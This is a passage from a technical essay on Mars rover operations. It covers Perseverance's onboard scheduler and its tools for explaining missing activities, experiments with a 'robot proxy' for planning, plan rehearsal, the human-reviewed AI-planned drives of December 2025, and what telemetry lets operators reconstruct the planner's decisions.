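E(t) must stay at or above the floor throughout the plan. The planner also checks peak power and the minimum lengths of sleeping and waking periods. If a time passes every check, the planner puts the activity there and goes on to the next one.

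The order of the list matters a great deal, because an early activity can take energy or time that a later one needs, and the planner will not move the earlier activity, even by ten minutes. The engineers call an activity's position on the list its priority, but this doesn't necessarily reflect scientific importance. A minor activity may sensibly go early because it has only one possible time.

Software on the ground orders the activities by rules of thumb, then adjusts the order with a "squeaky wheel" method, which moves up activities that repeatedly don't fit in the plan. Gaines and colleagues found it hard to choose good orders because the planner runs many times during the sol, under different circumstances each time.

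### When the schedule changes

According to *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025), the planner builds a new schedule when a plan begins, when the rover wakes up, and when an activity fails, aborts, ends much earlier or later than expected, or has waited too long to start. If nothing else has triggered a run, a timer does so about once an hour while the rover is awake. *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024) puts the total at about 15 reschedulings a sol.

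The rover keeps working while the planner calculates, so a start time could pass before the new schedule is ready. To avoid this, the planner does not schedule new activities to start within a short period called the commit window. Activities already committed to the window go ahead if their conditions hold.

A second program, the plan controller, makes smaller changes between reschedulings. If the rover is idle and the next activity is ready, the controller moves that activity earlier. If the activity is not ready, the controller delays it. If the delay grows too long, the controller vetoes the activity and leaves the planner to find another place for it.

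Suppose the wheel motors warm up sooner than the ground team predicted. The controller starts the drive early and it ends early, so the observations after it can start early too. The rover may then have enough time and energy for an optional activity. On a colder day, the heating takes longer and the controller delays the drive. If the drive can't start by its latest allowed time, it may not happen, even though nothing has broken.

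The schedule the operators saw before uplink is therefore a prediction. They need the rover's record of its decisions to find out what happened.

### Why the planner surprises experts

About nine times in ten, the Mars 2020 onboard planner starts an activity as early as its constraints allow, even where that wastes energy. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025) say in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* that operators may be surprised by how "dumb" it is. People who have run Mars rovers for years tend to expect the planner to make sensible use of a wide time window.

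Most of this comes from how the planner works. Operators can give a preferred start time, but if they leave the field empty, the planner uses the beginning of the window without checking what a later start might save. Mars is very cold in the morning, so a motor that needs a long warm-up at 8 a.m. may need only a short one at noon. Two activities that use the same motor can also share one warm-up if they run close together. The planner merges the heating when this happens, but it does not schedule activities close together for that purpose.

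An operator may give a time window of 08:00 to 13:00 expecting the rover to pick the best moment. But the planner treats every moment in the window as acceptable and normally takes the first one it can.

The team deliberately accepted some waste and went after the large inefficiencies. "This is not an optimal planner," Moffi and colleagues write. An early start can also be good for science. One film of dust devils ran two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for catching them, and a scientist was delighted. The better timing was luck, because the plan file has no field for dust devils.

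The rover may carry out an optional activity even when the ground model shows no energy for it, because the model's power estimates are conservative. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien found that 96% of optional activities ran successfully, so an operator would be wrong to take "optional" to mean "unlikely".

Some of the rover's behaviour is hard to predict even for someone who knows these habits. Hazelrig and colleagues report that workarounds in the heating software reduced its margins in ways users cannot see, so the rover occasionally seems to break the laws of physics. The team was also using three models of the rover's power and had not reconciled them.

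### What the team did about it

One remedy was to teach people about the bias. Hazelrig and colleagues recommend showing operators how the system tends to behave so they can work with it. A seminar was enough to teach simple ideas, but harder ones also required new tools. Operations leads fully trusted the planner only after watching it work for some time.

Another remedy was to optimise on Earth, where computing power is plentiful. A ground tool searches the window the operators have allowed for a time that uses less energy, then puts the result in a form the planner can use. The planner's bias toward the earliest permitted start does little harm if that start is also a good one.

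The team also had to deal with brittle activities, which have so little flexibility that a slow warm-up can make the planner drop them. If a heated activity has less than 15 minutes of flexibility, COCPIT adds a helper activity that starts 20 minutes earlier. The helper wakes the rover and begins the heating, so a small delay does not remove the activity from the plan. This uses extra energy, but operators do not have to learn the details of the heating software and apply them by hand.

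Time windows caused a different problem. The planner schedules blocks of work, and one block may combine requests from several teams. At first, the software allowed a block to run only at times that suited every team. If one team allowed 10:00 to 12:00 and another 11:30 to 14:00, the block could run only from 11:30 to 12:00. The engineers wanted to avoid breaking promises to the science teams, but the teams found the rule too strict and accepted a looser method of combining windows that should still work 99% of the time.

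Instrument teams can still restrict the timing of an observation that must happen at a particular time. Each restriction makes the rover easier to predict but gives up some of the flexibility that saves time and energy. If an activity may start only at noon, it will not run wastefully at 8 a.m., but the planner is more likely to drop it if the morning's work runs late.

These accounts come from the people who built and introduced the system. They are good evidence of what surprised operators, but weaker evidence that the remedies worked, because they do not compare the predictions of trained and untrained operators.

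### Getting people to state what they want

Constraints help only if operators can say what they want before the rover acts. Research on Mars rover teams suggests that this is harder than Hazelrig and colleagues believe. In their view, users already know what they want, and the challenge is getting them to say so early.

Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, interviewed ten people who had worked on Curiosity, six of whom had also worked on Perseverance. They wanted to learn how operators explain a plan's purpose to each other, as a guide to how they might one day explain it to a more autonomous spacecraft. They found that scientists began with rough ideas of what might be possible, then learned what they wanted by comparing plans, negotiating with colleagues and hearing what each option would require.

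Much of the work of explaining scientific goals to engineers depended on go-betweens. One operator described putting a lot of thought into "how to translate the science into intent" that engineers would understand. The missions created some of these coordinating roles months after operations began, when the need became obvious. Chan and colleagues conclude that designers should not assume a complete statement of intent exists before planning starts.

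Both views could be right about different constraints. A camera specialist probably knows at what hour shadows spoil a picture. But whether that picture matters more than a chemical measurement, on a day with energy for only one, depends on other people's work, and there may be no answer until somebody asks. Teams that delegate have to ask such questions more often, because they must decide in advance what the rover should do on a cold day or after a slow drive.

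The interviews have limits. Nine of the ten people worked at JPL, and all ten spoke before the onboard planner took control. They described explaining a purpose to other people, who can ask for clarification.

In a later study, *Soft Skills for Hard Missions* (2026), Chan, Kim and colleagues observed Perseverance's planning meetings over five sols, about two years after landing. They recorded 1,085 exchanges and behaviours among roughly 45 people, discarded about 500 as irrelevant and sorted the other 585 into 19 types. One type, the "Intent Translator", explains the motivation behind a decision. Another, the "Black Box Opener", explains how a particular machine or algorithm works, and was not among the types from the interviews.

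This shows that team members regularly gave both kinds of explanation aloud, but the evidence about delegation is indirect. By then the researchers were more interested in team skills than in autonomy, and the dates suggest they observed the team before the planner took over. Counting how often people explained a purpose also does not show how often others understood it.

Schnadt, Stack Morgan and colleagues (2022), in *Science Intent Capture Architecture for Science Planning on The Mars 2020 Mission*, say that long-term and daily planning needed closer coordination than on earlier missions if the rover was to meet its sampling goals. COCPIT does have a section for the scientific intent of each activity, but Connell and colleagues' list of what goes into the rover's plan file has no such entry. A colleague on Earth can look up why someone wanted a picture, while the planner has only the time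 window, the order and the other constraints. The engineer in the Atacama who took another panorama "for some reason" was in much the same position as the planner.

It may therefore help to ask scientists about particular cases instead of general goals. Someone who cannot rank ten observations may still know when a picture would become useless, or which of two measurements to give up if the battery is low. Those answers translate fairly directly into a time window, an order, or a label marking an observation as optional.

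### Crosscheck and the missing activity

Before uplink, a ground program called Copilot builds a predicted schedule with the same core method the rover uses. Sometimes an activity is missing from that schedule, which is harder to diagnose than an activity in the wrong place because there is nothing on the timeline to inspect. An earlier planning tool for the Spirit and Opportunity rovers let people drag activities within their limits, but it did not show why the planner had failed to do what they wanted. The Perseverance team built Crosscheck to explain those failures.

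Crosscheck begins by finding the first failure step, the earliest point in the placement order at which the missing activity would no longer fit. Suppose the activity was 80th in the order. Crosscheck runs the scheduler with roughly the first 40 activities and then tries to add the missing one. If it fits, the first failure step is later in the order; otherwise, it is earlier. Crosscheck halves the range with each run, so 100 activities need only about seven runs.

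This works because the scheduler never moves earlier activities when it adds later ones, so each new activity usually leaves less room than before. But some activities make later ones possible. For example, a measurement may need the drill to be stowed, and an earlier activity may stow it. Crosscheck leaves out such a requirement until every earlier activity that could satisfy it is in the partial plan.

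*Ground-Based Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover* (Yelamanchili, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) explains how to use Crosscheck's result. Crosscheck treats the activity placed just before the first failure step as the one in direct conflict with the missing activity. A planner can change that activity's constraints, change something placed before it, or change the missing activity itself. Changing anything placed after the failure step will not help. If the missing activity would have failed even in an empty plan, there is no conflict to resolve, and the planner may have to add an activity, such as stowing the drill.

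Crosscheck then looks for the smallest group of constraints that clash. It checks whether any single constraint has no valid interval, then tries every pair, then every group of three, until it finds a group with no time in common. With n constraints there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, so this could be slow, but the largest clash found in realistic plans involved three constraints. If all the constraints share a time, the failure came from the later checks, and Crosscheck lists every reason it finds, such as a low battery or heating outside the permitted hours.

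The display has five timelines, which show the activities already placed, those still waiting, those that failed, the energy used and the peak power. A user can step through the schedule as the software built it and click on an activity to see its valid intervals. Clicking on the energy line lists everything that has used energy so far, largest first. In one example, warming the wheel motors had used about 232 watt-hours and warming the arm about 162, far more than anything else on the list.

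Crosscheck does not determine which constraint should change. In one of Yelamanchili and colleagues' examples, an activity cannot run during a communications pass, but its time window conflicts with the pass. Scientists can't move the orbiter, so in practice they have to change the window. A person has to know that, and whether the observation would still be worthwhile at another time.

The energy list can also be misleading. Once the battery reaches full charge, the energy the rover used earlier no longer matters, but the 2020 version kept it on the list. That version also did not recommend specific changes to the constraints. Before uplink, Crosscheck explains a schedule built from predictions, so the rover may later drop a different activity for a different reason.

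Agrawal and colleagues tested Crosscheck with science planners every week during development. The planners could usually tell from its notes what to change. They had trouble with terms such as "valid intervals", and they couldn't understand everything on the screen without knowing that the scheduler works in priority order. The developers ran these sessions informally, before landing. Connell and colleagues still listed Crosscheck among the mission's planning tools in 2025, which suggests that people have found it useful.

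### A worked example

In this invented example, a parked rover's battery holds 500 watt-hours and must keep at least 300. For simplicity, the battery does not recharge during the plan, and each energy figure includes heating.

| Placement order | Activity | Allowed start | Energy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scan a rock with the arm | 09:00 only | 100 Wh |
| 2 | Test the steering motors | 08:00 to 13:00 | 90 Wh before noon, 50 Wh from noon |
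| 3 | Photograph a cliff | 10:30 to 11:00 | 40 Wh |

The planner schedules the scan for 09:00, which leaves 400 watt-hours in the battery. It then schedules the steering test for 08:00, the earliest time allowed, when the motors are cold. That leaves 310 watt-hours. The photograph would bring the battery down to 270, which is below the minimum, so the planner drops it.

All three activities could have fitted. If the planner had placed the photograph before the steering test, 360 watt-hours would have remained. A morning test would then have taken the battery below the floor, so the planner would have tried later times and chosen noon. The battery would have ended at 310 watt-hours.

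Crosscheck would find that the photograph fits alongside the scan but fails once the steering test is in the plan. It would name the steering test as the conflicting activity and the energy floor as the violated constraint. Restricting the steering test to start at noon or later would save 40 watt-hours, and all three activities would fit. Cutting the scan would be the wrong repair, even though the scan would top the list of energy users. Widening the photograph's window would not help, because the battery would still end up at 270.

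The repaired plan has only 10 watt-hours to spare. Suppose the scan runs long on Mars and uses 115 watt-hours instead of 100, leaving 385. The planner reschedules in the same order, placing the steering test first. That reserves 50 watt-hours for noon and leaves 335. The photograph would then take the battery down to 295, so the planner drops it again, even though it was scheduled before the test.

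If the scientists care more about the photograph, the operators need to express that too. They could place the photograph before the steering test or make the test optional. The rover would then take the photograph and skip the test.

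## Rehearsing a plan before the robot carries it out

A few calculations on Earth would have saved the cliff photograph in the last example, and Crosscheck does that kind of calculation for a schedule. Operators can also run the whole plan on a model of the robot to see where the robot would drive and what its instruments would record. Rehearsal suits delayed command because operators have hours to change the plan before uplink but usually can't change it afterwards.

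### What a mistake costs, and when

In the Atacama, the scientists wrote each plan after Zoë had stopped for the day. Stubbs notes that they could spend another hour or two improving it without significantly affecting the work in the field. Actions were easy to change at that stage. Once the rover had the plan, a mistake in it wasted time, energy and bandwidth. One bad action could also ruin the data from many later ones, as when a drive ended in the wrong place and every photograph that followed showed the wrong ground.

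If one plan in ten wastes a day and rehearsal catches half of these, the team saves a day for every twenty plans, with perhaps an hour's extra work on each. That is worthwhile on almost any remote mission, provided the team has the hour. Perseverance's team now takes less than six hours on average to plan one sol, according to Hazelrig and colleagues, so a slow simulation would use up a noticeable part of the shift.

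### The robot proxy

Stubbs proposed software called a robot proxy. While people write a plan, the proxy stands in for the distant robot and shows them how it would respond. The Atacama software mostly passed on a list of actions, but the proxy also includes a record of the scientists' goals, a model of the robot, and a program that checks the goals against the model.

The record of goals contains the actions and the relationships between them. Scientists can specify which measurements must cover the same patch of ground, how far apart two measurements should be, and which actions are worthless unless the robot completes the whole group. The planning software used in 2005 lacked this last option. The scientists used standard 180-metre drives to compare different places, so they needed a complete set of measurements from each. On day 17, the engineers discussed skipping the first half of a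 drive. One engineer objected that half a drive had no value to the scientists, but could not remember where he had read this. The engineers skipped it anyway, and the scientists rejected the result as invalid.

The robot model contains the robot's dimensions, the position and field of view of each instrument, the values each command accepts, and a list of instruments that are not working. It also includes a simple simulation of the wheels on the ground.

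The program checks the plan at three levels:

| Level | When the check runs | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| One action | As the scientist enters it | A broken instrument or a value outside the permitted range |
| One location | On request, after simulating all the actions there | Images that miss their shared target, or measurements the wrong distance apart |
| The whole plan | On request | Stops that are the wrong distance apart in a straight line |

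If a check fails, the proxy identifies the actions and constraint involved and offers repairs, such as changing a value, deleting an action or relaxing a required distance. Stubbs contrasts this with MissionLab, another planning tool, whose users play back a simulated mission and watch for errors themselves.

The exchange follows Clark's account of conversation, with the proxy either accepting a proposal or asking for a repair. Slightly simplified, the loop is:

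```
scientist proposes an action, a location or a whole plan
repeat:
    proxy checks the proposal against the robot model and the goals
    if every check passes:
        proxy confirms the proposal
        stop
    proxy shows which check failed and offers repairs
    while the scientist needs more information:
        proxy gives further detail
    scientist proposes a revised version
```

### One plan through the loop

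Zoë's scientists sometimes wanted a fluorescence image of freshly ploughed soil. In 2005 they assumed the trench was about twice its real width of 20 centimetres, and an engineer emailed them camera settings without units. "We tried to get an image of the plow trench, but we're way off," one of them said the next day.

The following invented plan uses Zoë's measurements, including the imager's 10-centimetre field of view. The imager's lens is 6 centimetres to one side of the centre of the box that holds it, and the scientist's setting, x, moves the box sideways from the rover's centre line. The photographed patch therefore extends from x − 11 to x − 1 centimetres, while the trench extends from −10 to 10. The whole patch lies inside the trench only if

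x − 11 ≥ −10 and x − 1 ≤ 10, so 1 ≤ x ≤ 11.

The scientist wants to plough a trench, photograph the soil inside it, and then drive to a second stop 90 metres away, give or take 2 metres.

1. The scientist copies a setting of 170 from an email that meant millimetres. The planning tool expects centimetres, so the action check rejects 170 as out of range.
2. The scientist tries 0, which looks like the right setting for a centred picture. The action check accepts it because the imager can move there. The location check then simulates the ploughing and the photograph, and finds that the patch extends 1 centimetre beyond the trench. The scientist asks for more detail and sees from a diagram that the lens is off-centre.
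3. The scientist enters 6. The patch now runs from −5 to 5, and the location check passes.
4. The plan check finds that the second stop is 94 metres away. The scientist moves it 4 metres closer on the map, and the proxy accepts the plan.

A setting of 0 would have worked if the trench had been 40 centimetres wide, so the objection in step 2 corrects the scientist's mental model as well as the plan. The proxy can raise this objection only because the scientist has specified that the photograph should show the trench, since 0 is a valid command on its own. Stubbs used the trench example to explain the design, but the working version could match targets only between the fluorescence imager and a spectrometer.

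### A first experiment, with multiple-choice plans

Stubbs first tested the idea on 36 Carnegie Mellon University students and staff with a background in computer science. Each person directed a simulated rover at an archaeological site, where three fragments of a stone tablet lay under dirt. For each fragment, they saw a map and five plans for scraping off the dirt, and had to choose the one correct plan. They could send up to three plans per fragment and received five new options each time.

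Before sending a plan, half of the participants could ask for a simple proxy: a scale drawing of the robot, the fragment and the area that one of the robot's instruments would cover. They sent a correct plan in 91% of trials, compared with 59% for the group without the proxy. Among the 30 people who completed the task, those with the proxy also needed significantly fewer attempts.

These figures are less impressive when compared with guessing. Someone picking plans at random would find a correct one within three attempts about 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), so people without the proxy did only a little better than chance. The instructions allowed proxy users to request two drawings before sending a plan. If the drawings made it obvious whether a plan was right, a person could check two of the five options and, if both were wrong, guess among the other three. That gives a 60% chance of success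 on each attempt and about 94% over three, so the proxy users could have achieved their score without learning anything about the robot.

*Using a Robot Proxy to Create Common Ground in Exploration Tasks* (Stubbs, Wettergreen and Nourbakhsh, 2008) nevertheless lists more accurate mental models among the results. The thesis makes the same claim, but its figures support it only weakly. On 14 questions about the robot's abilities, people who used the proxy averaged 54% and those without it averaged 45%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Given the group sizes and the spread of scores, the real effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 percentage points worse to 20 better.

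People who scored higher on the quiz tended to need fewer attempts, especially on the third fragment. This suggests that an accurate mental model helps with this task, though it does not show that the proxy produced one.

### A second experiment, with plans people wrote themselves

The second task was closer to real planning. Sixteen graduate students in robotics directed a simulated rover in a virtual Atacama Desert, eight with the full proxy and eight without. Each student examined three rocks. For each rock, they first marked a stop on a map, 95 to 105 metres from the previous stop. Then they wrote the drives, turns and instrument commands needed to capture the rock with both a fluorescence imager and a spectrometer. They could send up to three plans per rock.

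The proxy users could check their plans before sending them. The software listed any images that did not overlap enough and drew the ground each instrument would cover. Before seeing the data from a plan, everyone had to predict whether the images would overlap, how much of the rock would appear in each, and how far from the rock the rover would finish.

The table shows the main results. The p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if the proxy had no effect.

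| Measure | Result with the proxy | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Plans sent per rock | Fewer | Below 0.05 |
| Share of the rock visible in fluorescence images | Larger | Below 0.05 |
| Predicting whether images would overlap | More accurate | Below 0.01 |
| Predicting how much of the rock would be visible | More accurate | Below 0.01 |
| Estimating the final distance to the rock | Slightly more accurate | Below 0.1 |
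| Correctly identifying all the life on the rocks | 7 of 8 people, against 5 of 8 | Not significant |

The two groups' spectrometer images did not differ significantly, probably because the spectrometer's wider view made the rock easier to capture. The groups also placed their stops equally well, because people without the proxy calculated the distance themselves. The proxy seems to have helped most with the awkward geometry of turning, driving and aiming a camera with a narrow view.

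The evidence is probably weaker than the p-values suggest. The reported statistics appear to treat the 48 rock examinations as independent, although each student contributed three. Results from the same person tend to be similar, so the study contains less information than 48 independent cases would. The differences in the number of plans and in image coverage were only moderately strong and might not hold up under a stricter analysis.

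The more accurate predictions are also hard to interpret, because proxy users could look at a drawing of where the images would overlap just before predicting it. A correct answer may show only that they had read the drawing. Predicting how much of the rock would be visible took more thought, because the proxy had no information about the rock's location and users had to compare its drawing with the map. Asking them to make predictions for a final rock without the proxy would have shown how much they had learned.

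### A proxy that was never wrong

The same simulator, Gazebo, produced both the proxy's predictions and the behaviour of the "real" rover, which always turned slightly less than the commanded angle. The proxy's drawings therefore already allowed for this error, while the other group had to discover it from failed plans.

On real ground, the proxy would not reproduce the rover's exact error. A rover that turns 57 degrees instead of 60 and then drives 4 metres ends up about 21 centimetres to one side, enough to miss one of the experiment's 12-centimetre rocks. Because the proxy's model was perfect in the experiments, they cannot show what happens when a plan works in the proxy but fails on the terrain. By the end, every proxy user rated their confidence in their last plan 5 out of 5, compared with an average of 3.75 in the other group. That confidence was justified in this task, but it could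 be dangerous with a poor model.

To keep the task short in the second experiment, Stubbs also turned off the most original part of the design: the functions for defining targets, setting distances between actions and marking groups as all-or-nothing. The results support giving people feedback about geometry, but the experiment did not test whether recording scientific goals produces better plans.

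Field scientists might benefit more from the proxy than robotics students, who already know how robots move. But scientists work in teams and disagree about priorities, and Stubbs designed the proxy for a single user. She suggested repeating the studies with a real robot.

### Simulating a day on Mars

Before sending Perseverance a command load, the complete package of instructions, engineers rehearse it on a much more detailed model, an emulator called SSIM. Hazelrig and colleagues describe SSIM as a high-fidelity version of the rover's own flight software. Its starting state is set from rover data, so the rehearsal can reflect the rover's actual condition.

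Unlike Stubbs's proxy, the emulator can reveal commands that the flight software may reject, or sequences that may interfere with each other, before they waste a sol. These problems can occur even if the plan looks sensible on a timeline. The emulator does not test whether a picture will be scientifically useful.

The onboard planner made rehearsal harder because the same plan can now produce many different schedules. If ten activities can each finish early, on time or late, there are 59,049 (3¹⁰) combinations, not counting failures. The team's original idea, which Hazelrig and colleagues call "simulate the multiverse", was to explore the possible outcomes and prevent the bad ones. The team now simulates the most likely case, fixes any real problems and sends the plan.

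Hazelrig and colleagues argue that the simulation is usually enough because the rover's use is restricted. The cameras mostly work in daylight, many activities must follow others, and the instruments on the arm share heating. The team also avoids plans in which a sol could take two very different courses. In their example, nobody plans a drive and later finds that the rover drilled a rock instead. If the simulation misses a problem, the flight software can still resolve conflicts between activities and respond to faults.

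This seems a reasonable compromise for a mission with limited planning time, but it depends on the plans staying simple. If a robot chose its own scientific targets, its day could unfold in many more ways, and even the most likely one might be improbable.

### The drives of 8 and 10 December 2025

The Perseverance team put rehearsal to a new use in December 2025, when it let generative AI choose the rover's waypoints, the fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later. Human drivers usually place waypoints no more than 100 metres apart.

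The team used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which can interpret images, to analyse pictures from HiRISE, a camera orbiting Mars, and data on the ground's slope. Claude identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a continuous route with waypoints. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the model built the route from ten-metre segments, critiqued its own work and revised the waypoints. It also wrote the commands in the rover's markup language.

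People contributed to the finished drives, although JPL introduces the route as one made "without the input of human route planners". NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI* shows the first stretch on 10 December, which human drivers set using images the rover had taken of the ground ahead, and the zones that the rover's self-driving software had to stay inside. Anthropic adds that JPL engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. In one place, ground-level images that Claude had not seen gave a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, and the drivers divided the route more finely there.

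That correction is a good reason to review a route with different evidence from that used to plan it. A reviewer looking only at the orbital images might have missed the same detail. Each HiRISE pixel covers roughly 25 to 30 centimetres of ground, so a rock the size of one of Perseverance's wheels is only about two pixels across.

The engineers then ran the drive commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables. JPL says this was to ensure the instructions were fully compatible with the flight software. Anthropic describes a broader check of the rover's projected positions and possible hazards along the route.

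The large number of variables reflects how closely the team examined the simulated rover, not how many kinds of terrain the team simulated. One run can produce half a million values for a single set of ground conditions. A simulation can reveal a faulty command or, if it includes the terrain, a waypoint beside a known boulder, but it cannot reveal a rock missing from its map or determine how firmly the wheels will grip untested sand.

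The rover also chose its own path between waypoints. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the paths that the rover's navigation software considered from moment to moment on 10 December, as its cameras revealed the ground ahead. The team had rehearsed the waypoints without knowing exactly which path the rover would take.

Both drives succeeded, which shows that an AI model can draft usable routes on Mars when people and a simulator check them. Two drives are too few to compare its error rate with that of experienced drivers. According to Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, JPL's engineers estimate that the method will halve route-planning time. In August 2026, Loupia's *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* still described NASA as testing an AI tool for preparing the rover's routes.

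### How a rehearsed plan can still fail

Errors in the terrain model are the most obvious reason a rehearsal can mislead operators. In 2009, the Spirit rover drove into a sand trap on Mars and never got out. A rehearsal could have warned of such a trap only if its model had included the soft sand. Using the same map to plan and simulate a route makes errors harder to notice, because a mistake in the map affects both and the plan still appears to pass an independent test.

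Operators can find out how far to trust a rehearsal by saving its predictions and comparing them with the downlink. If a rover's last 20 drives mostly ended within half a metre of the predicted position, the team could rely on a plan that needs the rover to stop within 2 metres of a rock. They should require another look from the new position before accepting a plan that needs 10-centimetre accuracy. The comparison also shows which part of the model needs correcting. If the rover nearly always turns less than predicted, the engineers can adjust the simulated turn. Replaying the robot's decisions from recorded inputs can help when the cause is harder to find.

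Plans that branch at run time pose a different problem. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes the onboard planner as making on-the-spot scheduling decisions. The rover may therefore never run the schedule that people approved. In the earlier example, the scientists lost the cliff photograph because of such a change.

A team that cannot simulate every branch can rehearse a few difficult ones. It might run the plan once with a slow drive, once with a cold morning and once with a failed first activity, then ask whether the scientists would accept each result. The purpose is to find outcomes that nobody would have approved, even if the robot stays safe. Three runs will not catch every combination, but they would have exposed the fragile photograph.

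A plan can also pass every check without anyone understanding why it was designed that way. The simulator tests whether the robot can carry out the commands, and a proxy can test them against any goals people have entered. Neither test can show a reason that nobody recorded. For example, a waypoint placed ten metres north of the direct line to avoid soft sand looks the same in the command file as one placed there by mistake, and both may pass the simulation.

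This matters more when software writes the plan, because the operators may not have worked through the alternatives. If the rover later stops near that waypoint, they will not know whether they can safely move the waypoint. A short note such as "avoids ripples to the south; can move up to 3 metres north" would help. The reviewer could compare it with the images before uplink, and the next day's team would know the reason for the detour.

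## Choosing what the robot reports back

Operators can compare a rehearsal with what happened only if the robot sends back the right records, and every record takes up transmission capacity that could have carried a picture or a measurement. In *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, Castano, Vaquero and colleagues (2022) point out that engineering data compete with scientific data for a limited number of downlinks. Slow, narrow links are one reason to give a robot autonomy, but they also limit how much it can report about its decisions.

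JPL's missions use three main forms of engineering data. Channels are repeated measurements, such as a battery's voltage or a motor's temperature. Event records are short messages that the software writes when something happens. Data products are files, which can include a snapshot of the software's state. A team has to decide what each form includes and how often the robot sends it.

*Operations for Autonomy* (Verma, Ingham and colleagues, 2022) lists three questions that operators need to answer from these data: what state the spacecraft is in, what happened on board, and why the software made its decisions.

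### Why a list of successes can mislead

If a robot follows a timetable, operators can predict its day closely, and telemetry that matches the prediction is good evidence that all is well. An onboard planner weakens this check. *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) explains that a small change in the spacecraft's state can lead to a very different day that still meets the operators' goals. The planner can also hide a failing part by working around it.

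Suppose a rover's battery is slowly losing capacity, so the planner leaves out one optional picture on the first sol and two on the next. Every activity that runs succeeds, so a report listing only results would show no problem.

Castano and colleagues propose simulating many possible days before uplink, then later picking out the simulations in which the spacecraft acted as the real one did. If the battery ends at about 60% in those simulations but is at 50% on the real spacecraft, the planner's choices do not explain the gap. Verma and colleagues tried mock-ups of such tools with eight JPL scientists and operators, who investigated several anomalies during two simulated flybys of Neptune's moon Triton. Verma and colleagues report that the tools supported the work, but describe no comparison with existing tools.

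### Five tiers of records

The table sorts possible records by the question each one helps to answer. It uses the invented plan from earlier, in which a rock scan took more energy than expected and the planner dropped a cliff photograph to save energy for a steering test.

| Tier | Question | Record for the lost photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | What did the robot do? | The scan and the steering test ran; the photograph did not |
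| State | What condition were the robot and its surroundings in? | The battery held 385 watt-hours after the scan |
| Inputs to the decision | What information did the software use? | A charge estimate of 385, a floor of 300, the placement order and the energy each activity should need |
| Options rejected | What else did the software consider, and what ruled it out? | The photograph would have left 295 watt-hours, which is below the floor |
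| Full trace | How did the software reach its decision, step by step? | The times still open to each activity after every check and every placement |

The daily robot report in the Atacama covered outcomes and some of the state, so it explained a misplaced photograph but not a missing follow-up. Including the probability of chlorophyll at each quick check, a small record from a higher tier, would have helped a great deal. Each probability takes one byte when sent as a whole percentage, which adds up to five bytes for a standard drive.

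State and inputs are easy to confuse because they often contain the same number. Perseverance's planner, for example, uses a battery charge estimated by a separate program, according to *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025). An operator needs that estimate to understand the planner's decision, and independent measurements to check whether the estimate was right.

Reporting rejected options is useful because software can also leave out activities it hasn't considered. To save computing time, Perseverance's planner considers only a limited number of activities at once and holds the others in a "hopper". Parjan and Gaines tested this with a plan of 20 activities and a limit of 10. The first run scheduled ten activities, the second added five, and the third added the last five. An operator who saw only the first schedule might have thought the planner had rejected the other ten.

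An activity can therefore be missing because it is still in the hopper, because the planner tried it and found no room, or because its time window has passed. Each case needs a different response, and a code of a few bits beside each missing activity could distinguish them.

### Perseverance's schedule summaries

*Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) describes how Perseverance's engineers had to choose how much the rover's planner should report. In flight, the planner had run between 5 and 55 times a sol, with a mean of about 16. Later totals from Chien give the same average, with 10,688 runs over 656 sols by 25 September 2025. Each run involves complex decisions and many versions of the schedule before the final one. A full account of every run would take a lot of data, but a single report at the end of the sol could hide dozens of changes of plan.

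The engineers' solution was a compact file called PlanSummary. It contains a snapshot of the whole schedule, including whether each activity is waiting, running or finished, and the conditions at the beginning and end. In the table's terms, it covers outcomes, some of the state and the starting point of the planner's calculation, but not the steps in between.

A series of snapshots is sometimes enough to reveal the reason for a decision. In one of Parjan and Gaines's tests, activity C could run only if A had succeeded and B had finished. The first schedule contained all three. The test engineer then made A fail, and by the fourth schedule C was gone, though two later activities remained. Someone could work out why by comparing the schedules with the constraints in the plan.

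Energy and heating are harder to work out in this way because many activities contribute to the total and the snapshot does not include the planner's intermediate calculations. For these cases, the team uses a diagnostic tool called test_gen to replay the robot's decisions on the ground from recorded inputs. Reich and Chien say the tool runs the planner's own scheduling code from the initial conditions in flight and produces a full trace of the steps. It also reconstructs the planner's forecasts of energy, peak power and equipment use.

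An investigation of the lost photograph would go roughly like this:

1. The operators find the first summary in which the photograph is missing.
2. They load that run's initial conditions, including the charge of 385 watt-hours, along with the plan they sent to the rover.
3. They run the same version of the scheduling code with detailed logging turned on.
4. They check that the new schedule matches the one in the rover's summary. If it doesn't, some input or setting is wrong, and they cannot rely on the trace.
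5. They read the trace. It shows the planner reserving 50 watt-hours for the steering test, then finding that the photograph would leave only 295.

The rover doesn't have to send the trace, because the ground computer makes a new one. The operators can also change one number and run the code again. If the battery had held 390 watt-hours, the photograph would have fitted exactly, so the scan used 5 watt-hours too many. Turning the trace into an explanation a geologist can use is a separate job.

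SSIM, the emulator used to rehearse each plan, forecasts what the planner may do, whereas test_gen reconstructs what the planner did. Connell and colleagues note that SSIM has to rely on predicted temperatures and battery charge. It also reschedules at different times from the rover because activity durations differ between the two.

Reich and Chien give no figures for how often the team has needed test_gen or how quickly the team can answer a question with it. The main argument for it is its design, which is sound as long as the recorded conditions are complete.

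### The plan as it actually ran

Most team members need to know only what ran and when, preferably in a form they already use. They do not need a trace, but they can no longer rely on the approved schedule for this information.

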